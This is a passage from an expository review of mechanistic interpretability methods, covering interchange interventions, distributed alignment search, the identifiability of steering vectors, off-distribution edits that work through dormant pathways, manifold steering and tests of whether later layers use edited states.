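The network has already worked out the answer here, because only the sign of the first number matters from this point on. Now take the false hypothesis that the site stores p, which later layers compare with q. The map translates the four activations into (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the researcher swaps the first coordinate. With 01 as the base and 10 as the source, (2, 2) becomes (3, 2). The algorithm now compares the source's p, which is 1, with the base's q, which is also 1, and predicts 0. So the map sends (3, 2) to an activation such as (−5, 7), from which the network answers 0. The map works as a lookup table:

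| Source | Base 00 | Base 01 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1, 1): 0 | (1, 2): 1 | (1, 3): 0 | (1, 4): 1 |
| 01 | (2, 1): 0 | (2, 2): 1 | (2, 3): 0 | (2, 4): 1 |
| 10 | (3, 1): 1 | (3, 2): 0 | (3, 3): 1 | (3, 4): 0 |
| 11 | (4, 1): 1 | (4, 2): 0 | (4, 3): 1 | (4, 4): 0 |

The network determines only the four diagonal entries, where the base and source are the same. The builder of the map fills in the other twelve, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. To show instead that the site stores q, the builder changes eight of those twelve entries, and IIA is again 100%. The twelve swapped states are off-distribution, so the network may be producing its outputs through dormant pathways.

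No rotation can do this. For the same base and source, the first number of the edited activation would lie between 1 and 2, whichever rotation the researcher chose. The network would output 1 where the algorithm predicts 0, so the test would correctly count against the hypothesis.

### Flexible maps on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tried to find one by training a RevNet, an invertible neural network, in place of the rotation in DAS.

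The first experiment used the pairwise equality task from the original DAS work and a small three-layer network. With rotations, the algorithms that store equality answers fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with RevNet maps they fitted almost perfectly in every layer. Depending on which maps they used, a researcher might have concluded that the equality answers are absent from the third layer or present in every layer. More worryingly, the most flexible maps reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

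An algorithm that copies the first object was harder to fit, and stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of the RevNet, because further checks suggested that the activations still contained the object's identity. A RevNet of a given size therefore cannot fit every algorithm that the theorem allows.

The second task used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Ana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task, but RevNet maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. For the largest model, which began to solve the task around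 training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. Rotation scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

These results go beyond the theorem, because a random network doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption. A random network has learned no algorithm for the task, so the solution must have come from the map. Ordinary testing on held-out examples did not expose this problem, but IIA was low on a harder test, in which the sentences used names that had not appeared during training.

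### How flexible the map should be

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Rotations may miss variables that a network uses, but more flexible maps may find variables that it doesn't use, and researchers have no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. A similar dispute arose over probes, because a sufficiently complex probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers proposed several ways to limit or measure a probe's complexity but never agreed on one.

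Non-linear representations exist. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's length. The evidence for language models is weaker. Some arrange the days of the week in a circle, but DAS can handle this case because a circle lies in a plane, which DAS can swap by using two dimensions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear representation. That is some reason to start with rotations, though most researchers have looked only for linear representations.

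The simplest reply to the theorem is therefore to allow only linear maps. A later layer can easily read information that a linear map can extract, so the restriction favours variables that the network could plausibly use. It also rules out lookup tables like the one above. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks encode information, and a high IIA does not test that assumption. The restriction also does not guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 alignments using whole neurons, a stricter limit than allowing any rotation.

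Comparing the trained network with random ones is a useful second check. The rotations in the Alpaca study passed, but RevNet maps fail on Pythia because they score as well before training as after. Passing shows that the score depends on something the network learned, but the check cannot distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network and fail on the random ones.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* replies directly to the theorem and connects it to an older dispute. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that the notion of implementing a computation is trivial if it requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones. David Chalmers answered that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to each other. The theorem strengthens Putnam and Searle's objection, because the swaps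 cause the outputs that the algorithm predicts and so meet this causal requirement too.

The paper accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, since each map gives a way to control the network. It denies that every such implementation is a good explanation, because researchers usually want to know what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child judges each pair and then compares the two judgements, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell the arrows apart. A lookup table built from shapes and faces would give no prediction about arrows. The paper also cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who located causal variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models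 would perform on variants of a task.

I'd put this reply ahead of a blanket preference for linear maps, because it gives an experiment that can go against the hypothesis.

 

Testing on new inputs leaves open how different those inputs need to be. RevNet maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with new names. Two algorithms may also make the same predictions on every new input anyone tries.

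### Steering vectors that the output cannot tell apart

Steering involves no stated algorithm, but a similar question arises about the vector: does its effect on the output single it out? Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it does not. Let o(h) be the model's logits, the scores for each possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities, given an activation h. For a small edit,

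o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is a matrix of sensitivities, known as the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes with one number in the activation. Suppose the later layers ignore some vector n to first order, so that Jn = 0. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and steering with v + n has the same approximate effect as steering with v. The same holds for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

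For example, suppose an activation has three numbers and the model's two logits equal the first two. When α is 1, steering with either (2, 1, 0) or (2, 1, 5) raises the logits by 2 and 1. The two vectors are about 66 degrees apart, but we can't tell from the output which one was added.

These vectors share the part that affects the output, (2, 1, 0). In general, v is the sum of a part that affects the output through J and a part that J maps to zero, and every equivalent vector has the same first part. The output may therefore still determine the part that affects it, so the result does not make steering vectors arbitrary. It does mean that an angle between two steering vectors is weak evidence that they work differently. The 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which were geometrically distinct but had similar effects, might differ partly in components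 that do not affect the output.

J varies from prompt to prompt, so the argument also requires a direction n that the model ignores on all the relevant prompts. Language models have far more logits than activation dimensions, so J may not ignore any direction exactly. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice it nearly ignores most of them. As evidence, they report that activations recorded on 200 prompts varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

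This estimate measures how activations vary, whereas J measures how the output responds to changes in them. A direction in which activations hardly vary on ordinary prompts could still have a large effect on the output when the activation is pushed along it. The sample of 200 prompts is also small. If each prompt contributed one activation, the sample could show variation in at most 199 dimensions, so over 90% of the dimensions in either model would look inert regardless of their effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against the Jacobian.

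### What the steering experiments show

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the two models on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector v, added a random vector perpendicular to it, and compared the text the model produced with and without the addition. The trait scores were mostly similar, so they concluded that the two vectors were equivalent.

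But adding a vector perpendicular to v can still change the model's output. In the three-number example, (−1, 2, 0) is perpendicular to (2, 1, 0), and adding it changes both logits. The vectors added in the main test also had a length of 1, and the paper does not report the length of v. If v had a length of 10, the addition would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and even a model that responded equally to every direction would probably produce similar text.

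Similar scores also mean little unless both vectors steer the model, because two vectors with no effect would produce identical scores. The paper gives trait scores for unsteered text only as the zero-strength point on a chart, and its main effect sizes compare one steered condition with the other.

Even so, on prompts like those used to build the vectors, the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness differed by up to about 0.7 standard deviations, which is not negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers for these traits. But noise would normally make the figure smaller, because it increases the standard deviation by which the difference is divided.

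A further test is more informative because the added perpendicular vector is as long as v and the comparison includes the unsteered model. The table shows how far steering with v moved the logits, and how much further adding the perpendicular vector moved them.

| Trait | Qwen: steering with v | Qwen: adding the perpendicular vector | Llama: steering with v | Llama: adding the perpendicular vector |
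|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

In Qwen, adding these vectors moved the logits about as far as steering did. In Llama, it moved them between 54% and 84% as far.

Venkatesh and Kurapath read the same data as support for equivalence, because adding a perpendicular vector shifted the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length did. The first shift was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times as large in Llama. But the replacement moves the activation further. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moves it by one length of v, while replacing v with a random vector, which in thousands of dimensions will be almost perpendicular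 to v, moves it by about √2 lengths. A model equally sensitive to every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, which is close to Qwen's ratios. Llama's lower ratios probably reflect its stronger response to v than to random vectors, which is a reason to think that v is special.

Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that random additions change the logits in incoherent ways that average out over a text, leaving the trait score much the same. That may be true, but they prove something different. Their proof concerns vectors that leave the output unchanged, whereas this explanation would mean that a formality score is too coarse to distinguish outputs that differ. A direct test would compute J on many prompts, find vectors that it maps almost to zero, scale them to the length of v, and check whether adding them changes the logits.

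They also list assumptions that would single out one steering vector, for example that the true vector has few non-zero entries, or that its effect is stable across contexts while spurious correlations change. Their experiments do not test whether imposing these assumptions recovers a unique vector. As with the restriction to linear alignment maps, researchers would need separate evidence that the assumptions hold in the model they are studying.

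## Interventions that create internal states the model never reaches by itself

The lookup table for XOR fitted a false hypothesis because its builder could choose how the network responded to states that no input produces. Such a table has to be built deliberately, but a plain linear swap can also put a network into an off-distribution state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the network may then give the predicted answer through a pathway it does not otherwise use.

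### A network with an unused route

Their smallest example takes a number x and computes three internal values, (x, 0, x). The output layer multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the network returns its input:

0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x

Only neuron 3 carries the input to the output. Neuron 1 holds the input but doesn't affect the output, and neuron 2 could change the output but is zero on every input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. If a site stores the input, replacing its base value with its source value should change the output from 1 to 5.

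| What the researcher copies from the source | Edited state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row the direction is v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), which has a component of 2.83 along v. Adding 2.83v to the base state adds (2, 2, 0), and the output becomes 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5.

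This works for every pair of inputs, so v has an IIA of 100%. But neuron 3 still holds the base input's value of 1. The edit takes the difference between the inputs from neuron 1, which the output ignores, and writes half of it into neuron 2, which is otherwise dormant. A researcher could correctly claim to control the output through v, but would have little reason to say that the network itself uses v.

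### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Ana and Ben, where the right completion is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is a good test site because it contributes very little, so a method that locates the signal there has probably gone wrong.

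They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Their main measure was the gap between the logits of the right name and the repeated name. The gap averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the repeated one. A reduction of 100% closes the gap, and a larger reduction makes the repeated name more probable.

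| What they copied | Reduction in the gap | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP compresses 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on its output. Patching along only the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions therefore does nothing. But removing this part from the direction took away most of the direction's effect, much as v would stop working without neuron 1. Copying the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual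 stream, every direction can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part of the residual stream direction that three of the name-copying heads do not read. That direction kept nearly all of its effect.

They tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which makes it hard to treat the original directions as something the MLP learned.

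They expect the problem to be common. Any MLP between the heads that write a signal and the heads that read it receives the signal through the residual stream, so its hidden activations will vary with the signal, including along directions that don't affect its output. Some other hidden direction will write the vector that the later heads read, because the MLP can write in every direction of the residual stream. DAS only has to combine a direction of the first kind with one of the second.

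In a related experiment on facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the model's answer through the same kind of unused route. They also showed that ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by slightly changing one MLP's weights, is closely equivalent to an edit of this type across a range of layers. This would explain why other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

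### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the measurements but reject the word "illusion". They argue, in part, that normal practice would have caught both examples. GPT-2 gets the name task right more than 90% of the time, so they regard an IIA of 4.2% in the MLP as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit gap can halve without changing the model's answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the experiment with facts, DAS trained on a single pair of facts and had to succeed only on that pair, which any direction that makes the model output the source's answer would do. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the name task themselves, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, in agreement with the earlier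 research.

This is a good defence of DAS as its developers use it, but it is weaker as a general defence. A model often spreads a signal over several components, so a component that closes half the gap matters, and three of them together would change the answer. In the three-neuron network, the disputed direction scores perfectly on every new pair, so a high IIA on held-out inputs cannot rule the problem out in principle.

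Their deeper objection is that nothing in linear algebra makes neurons the right units of description. The output of the three-neuron network is 2h₂ + h₃, which one can also write as

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

On an input x this is x − x + x. In this description, the network holds three copies of its input, two of which cancel, and patching along v replaces one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this for their toy example. They argue against it for GPT-2 because a similar description would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. It would also mean that nearly every MLP between a component that writes to the residual stream and one that reads from it contains two strong signals that happen to cancel.

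Wu and colleagues also argue that the diagnostic test, which removes the part of a direction that does not affect the output, can reject a genuine variable. The direction of neuron 3 is (0, 0, 1). The test reduces it to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this happens because the shortened vector is left at a length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to 1, which gives 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the result worse, but the calculation does not support this. The rescaled test still cannot separate neuron 3 from the disputed direction v in this network, because both pass. The output is a single number, so only one direction affects it, and both vectors reduce to that direction. An MLP with 768 outputs does not have this problem.

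As the reply argues, natural activations do vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine variable may have a large ignored part. The null result from copying the whole MLP and the success with random weights are therefore better evidence against the MLP direction than the size of its ignored part. The two sides are also closer than the exchange suggests, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

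### How often edits leave the natural range

In the three-neuron network, natural states have the form (x, 0, x). Patching neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5), and patching along v gives (3, 2, 1). Neither state has that form, so both are off-distribution. Grant and colleagues show that edits that replace part of a state typically produce off-distribution states.

Suppose the natural states of some class fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin, and take two states on its edge, (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. Rotating the axes, as DAS does, would not help, because rotation leaves a circle unchanged. More generally, Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex regions that no coordinate swap can leave are boxes whose sides line up with the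 axes.

The proof says that some swaps leave the region, not that most do. If natural states fill the circle evenly, only about 9% of random swaps land outside it. How far real edits go is a matter for measurement, and Grant and colleagues measured three kinds:

- adding a difference of means in Llama 3 8B, in a task where the model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity
- replacing activations in the same model with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary
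- swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS, in the price task from the Alpaca study

They compared the edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the edited states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this does not invalidate the methods or their published results.

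The distance from the model's natural states also varies widely between experiments. Shih and colleagues used steering vectors 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, whereas *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports edits that stayed within the natural range on the two measures it checked.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it does not affect how the rest of the network behaves. The state (1, 0, 5) is harmless because its unusual feature is the mismatch between neurons 1 and 3, and the output does not depend on neuron 1. A divergence can also be harmless in a direction that later layers do use. Suppose a coordinate is normally 1 when another variable is low and 3 when it is high, and later layers use only the coordinate's sign. A swap can pair a 1 with a high value of the variable.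 No input produces this combination, but the coordinate is still positive, so the network behaves as before.

A divergence is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural states leave inactive, or if it changes behaviour in situations the researcher has not tested. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how ordinary steering can do this. It takes a state with four numbers and computes three units:

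unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if any unit is positive and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. The steering vector is the difference of means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The researchers add it to each B state.

| State | Activation | Units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
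| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

Steering succeeds both times. But on (0, 0, 1, 0) it works entirely through unit 3, which is zero for every natural state, so this success is not evidence of how the network normally arrives at A. On (0, 0, 1, 1) it works through unit 1, as one of the natural A states does. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking which units become active as well as the answers, and Grant and colleagues suggest such checks as a practical safeguard.

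Grant and colleagues then extend the network with a number that represents context and a third possible answer, C. With the context at 0.5, the first steered state still produces A. At 0.8 it produces C, because unit 3 has already pushed it part of the way there. The unedited network would not produce C at that value. A researcher who tested only low context values would think the edit was safe. No experiment can cover every context, so they recommend reporting how far edited states diverge from natural ones and testing edits in varied contexts.

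Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. An engineer who wants answer A needs only a control claim, and editing unit 3 works as well as any other method, provided the edit also works in the contexts where the engineer will use it. The same edit would undermine a native-use claim. A divergence that leaves the output unchanged can still mislead a researcher studying an intermediate layer, where the activations may differ before the effect disappears. A divergence may even be what the researcher wants, because testing whether the network ignores a direction requires changing the activation along it.

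### Training edits to stay close

One remedy is to add a penalty to the DAS training loss. For each swap, Grant and colleagues average natural states in which the variables have the values the swap should produce, then penalise the edited state's distance from that average. In the Alpaca price task, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA.

They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces for the algorithm's variables. The setting was artificial, with ten classes, 18-dimensional activations, and only two dimensions that mattered. Training on the penalty alone reduced the distance along those two dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% in both cases. The alignments also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, IIA on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each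 0.1 increase in the distance.

The transfer result is more interesting because it suggests that closeness to natural states reflects something that IIA on familiar classes does not capture. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. Another difficulty is that an average of natural states need not be a natural state, so pulling edits towards it may produce states the network never reaches by itself. In their steering example, the average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the network therefore answers B.

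Other researchers try to intervene less. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses activation capping, which edits an activation only when it has moved into an unwanted region. This should reduce the total disturbance, but a small edit can still switch on a dormant unit with a low threshold.

### Steering along the curve of natural states

If the natural states lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steer along the curve instead. In one task, they ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They group the layer 28 activations by correct answer, average each group, and fit a smooth curve through the seven averages, which form a loop in the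 order of the week. To steer from one day to another, they replace the model's activation with successive points along the loop.

The path matters because a straight line cuts across the curve on which the days lie. If the days were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, where no day is much closer than any other. In the experiments, following the curve moved the model's probability from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while on straight paths it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the midpoint of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single possible answer.

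Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's natural output probabilities and measured how far steering took the outputs from it. Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs stayed on average 2.8 times closer to this curve when steering followed the curve of activations than when it followed a straight line. They then searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The activations they found matched the curve of natural activations much better than a straight line did, although the fit was only moderate for ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a model predicting numbers drawn from a bell curve. Steering in a straight line towards a new average made the predictions too spread out, while steering along the curve kept their shape.

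These results are good evidence that the curve matters to the model's outputs, and following it is a better way to steer part of the way between two values. At full strength the advantage disappears, since both paths end at the same average activation. The curve is also partly the researcher's construction. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) notes that the method fixes the shape of the concept, such as a loop for weekdays, before fitting anything, and declines to claim that a true smooth surface of activations exists. Points between two averages are interpolations, and perhaps no input produces them. Nobody yet knows what shape refusal would have, since it has no obvious order like the days of the week. Wurgaft and colleagues list such concepts, along with outputs longer than one token, as future work.

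They suggest that fitting curves to natural activations would help rule out the degenerate alignments that Sutter and colleagues constructed. It probably would, because those alignments depend on assigning convenient meanings to states that no input produces. But their own experiments steer only the answer, and the choice between algorithms depends on intermediate variables.

### Natural states and native use

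Keeping an edit close to natural states makes a dormant pathway a less likely explanation of its success, but it is not enough to show that the model uses the edited representation when it runs normally. Copying the whole state of the three-neuron network from input 5 gives (5, 0, 5), which is a natural state, and the output is 5, but this does not show which neuron carries the number to the output. Similarly, the model may have largely settled which day to name by layer 28 of 32, in which case moving the activation from Tuesday to Friday would change the answer whatever steps had led to it. Closeness is also not strictly necessary, since patching neuron 3 correctly identifies the neuron that carries the number to the output even though it creates an off-distribution state.

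A native-use claim also needs evidence from unedited runs. Makelov and colleagues provide some for their residual stream direction. On ordinary prompts, activations along this direction clearly separate sentences in which the repeated name comes first from those in which it comes second. The attention heads that earlier research identified as the source of this signal write to the direction. It also lies close to the direction that most affects which name the later heads attend to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The MLP fails the equivalent check, because its output along the direction that the later heads read hardly depends on the order of the names until it is patched.

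## Testing whether later computation uses the edited state

Researchers can also test a native-use claim by checking what later layers do with an edited value. If an activation stores a variable, editing it should change the later results that depend on that variable in the way the variable's meaning requires. For example, changing a stored bank balance should change the balance after the next deposit by the same amount. Researchers can run this check only if they know what the correct consequence would be.

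In an early example, *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, found a representation of the board in its activations, and edited that representation to control the network's predictions. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) achieved the same control with simple vector arithmetic. Shih and colleagues designed a similar test for 7-billion-parameter language models and then asked whether ordinary steering vectors act in the same way.

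### A running state with one hidden bit

The model starts from a given state, reads a list of moves and works out where they lead. There are eight states, which one can write as 1, i, j and k, each with a plus or minus sign. Each move multiplies the state on the left by i, −i, j or −j, following the rules for quaternions, a number system in which order matters:

i · i = j · j = −1

i · j = k

j · i = −k

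Starting from 1, the move i followed by j leads to j · i = −k, while j followed by i leads to i · j = k. The letter is the same either way and can be found by counting each kind of move. The model has to keep track of the sign, however, because it depends on the order of the moves. A second version of the task uses the symmetries of a square, where the letters behave the same way but the sign follows a different rule.

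Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the letter and sign after every move, using arbitrary codes for this notation. Suppose it has just written +k. The researchers edit the activation at the sign so that it represents −k, but leave the text unchanged. The next state then depends on whether the model computes from the edited −k or the written +k.

| Next move | Result from k, as written | Result from −k, as edited |
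|---|---|---|
| i | −j | j |
| −i | j | −j |
| j | i | −i |
| −j | −i | i |

A model that computes from the edited state should give the results in the right-hand column. If the edit merely made the model more likely to write "minus", its results would match that column for only two of the four moves.

### The edit and its controls

Shih and colleagues built the edit by taking the difference of means between the two signs of each letter at layer 12. They used these differences to define a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register, and the edit adds the part of the relevant difference that lies in it. Four letters give only four differences, so it is unclear where the other dimensions come from. This hardly affects the result, because of the 3,584 dimensions, one was enough for the full effect in the quaternion version and two were enough in the square version.

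After the edit, the next sign followed the edited state in 80% of held-out cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the square version. With edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or outside the register, it did so in only about 2% of cases. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing because the model still computed correctly from the original state.

The researchers also tested the original model and a version fine-tuned to give only final answers. A probe could read the current sign perfectly in all three models because the sign is the token at that position. But the edit redirected only the model that had learned to write the running state. The other two stayed near 50%. They had not learned to compute the next sign reliably, so the edit had no dependable update to redirect.

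Two further controls test whether the edit supplies a state that later computation uses or only pushes the model towards an answer. The move-swap control keeps the edited state fixed and changes the next move. When the edited state is −k, the sign should be plus after i and minus after j, so an edit that always pushed towards the same sign would fail on one of the two moves.

The conflicting-continuation control addresses the possibility that the copied activation already contains the next answer. The prompt lists all the moves before the model writes anything, so the activation at the current state might already contain that answer, and copying it from another run could transfer the answer too. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), swapping the earliest of the activations tested gave the source prompt's answer in 90% of cases. But the two prompts shared their last input,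 so the result would be the same whether the swap transferred the source's state or its answer.

Shih and colleagues test whether the model copies the source run's answer or applies the base run's next move by choosing a source run whose next sign is wrong for the base run. For example, the source run has reached −k, and its next move, j, gives −i. The base run's next move is i, which should turn −k into j. The model writes "minus" if it copies the source's answer and "plus" if it applies the base run's move.

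The table shows how often the model followed the edited state and the current move. The researchers report the move-swap results, and the conflicting-continuation results for Mistral, as differences between two rates. These differences are converted to percentages here by assuming that the model always wrote one of the two signs.

| Test | Qwen, quaternions | Qwen, square | Mistral, quaternions | Mistral, square |
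|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sign after the edit | 80% | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| Move swap | 79% | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| Conflicting continuation | 80% | 90% | 93% | 94% |

These controls make the design more informative than a count of changed outputs. A stored sign and a push towards one answer can both produce the right output for a particular move, so a count cannot distinguish them. The researcher can distinguish them by varying the move so that the same edit has to produce different outputs.

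In these tests the researchers supplied a correct trace up to the point of the edit. When Qwen wrote its own trace, they kept only the runs that were correct up to that point, 46% in the quaternion version and 77% in the square version. The next sign then followed the edit in 66% and 90% of cases, respectively. The quaternion result fell short of the 70% threshold they had set beforehand. The model usually stayed on the edited path for later states too, but this is weaker evidence of a lasting internal change, because the model can read the altered sign from its own text once it has written it.

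### A changed state or a reversed answer

The controls do not rule out one possibility, that the edit leaves the stored state unchanged and reverses whatever sign the model is about to write. Such an edit would pass every test in the table, because changing k to −k reverses the sign of the next state whichever move follows, for every state in both versions of the task.

The edit seems unlikely to reverse the answer directly instead of changing the stored sign, since it is a small linear change at an earlier token. A task in which one move always resets the sign to plus could rule this out. If that move came next, changing the stored sign should make no difference, whereas reversing the answer would produce a minus. Neither version of the task has such a move, because every move can be undone.

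Shih and colleagues also tested which attention connections carry the edit's effect. In the quaternion version, disabling a single connection in layer 22, from the current sign to the position where the model predicts the next one, removed 94% of the effect. In the square version, disabling any single connection removed no more than about a quarter of it, and disabling a fixed set of four removed 69% on average. A variable can therefore be compact even when the computation that updates it is spread across several connections.

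The layer 22 result fits a model that looks up the stored sign to compute the next one. The researchers also report that the model gives the right next sign in 82% and 79% of unedited cases on two datasets, which they take as evidence that disabling the connection does no general damage. If those figures come from runs with the connection disabled, as that reasoning implies, they also suggest that the model can usually compute the next sign without it when nothing has been edited. The model may have a backup, perhaps one that copies the written sign before layer 12. The evidence that later computation uses the edited value is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model normally relies on this connection.

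### What function vectors do in the same task

Function vectors are a natural comparison because they seem to make a model perform whole tasks. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) built them from prompts that demonstrate a task with examples, such as a list of words and their opposites.

1. For each attention head, average its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
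2. Run the model on prompts in which the example answers are shuffled, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Select the heads with the largest effects across tasks and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

Todd and colleagues built the vector from 10 attention heads in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 100 in Llama 2 70B. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the model raised average accuracy on six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The effect dropped sharply when they added the vector in late layers, which suggests that the vector triggers further computation and does not simply raise the probability of particular words.

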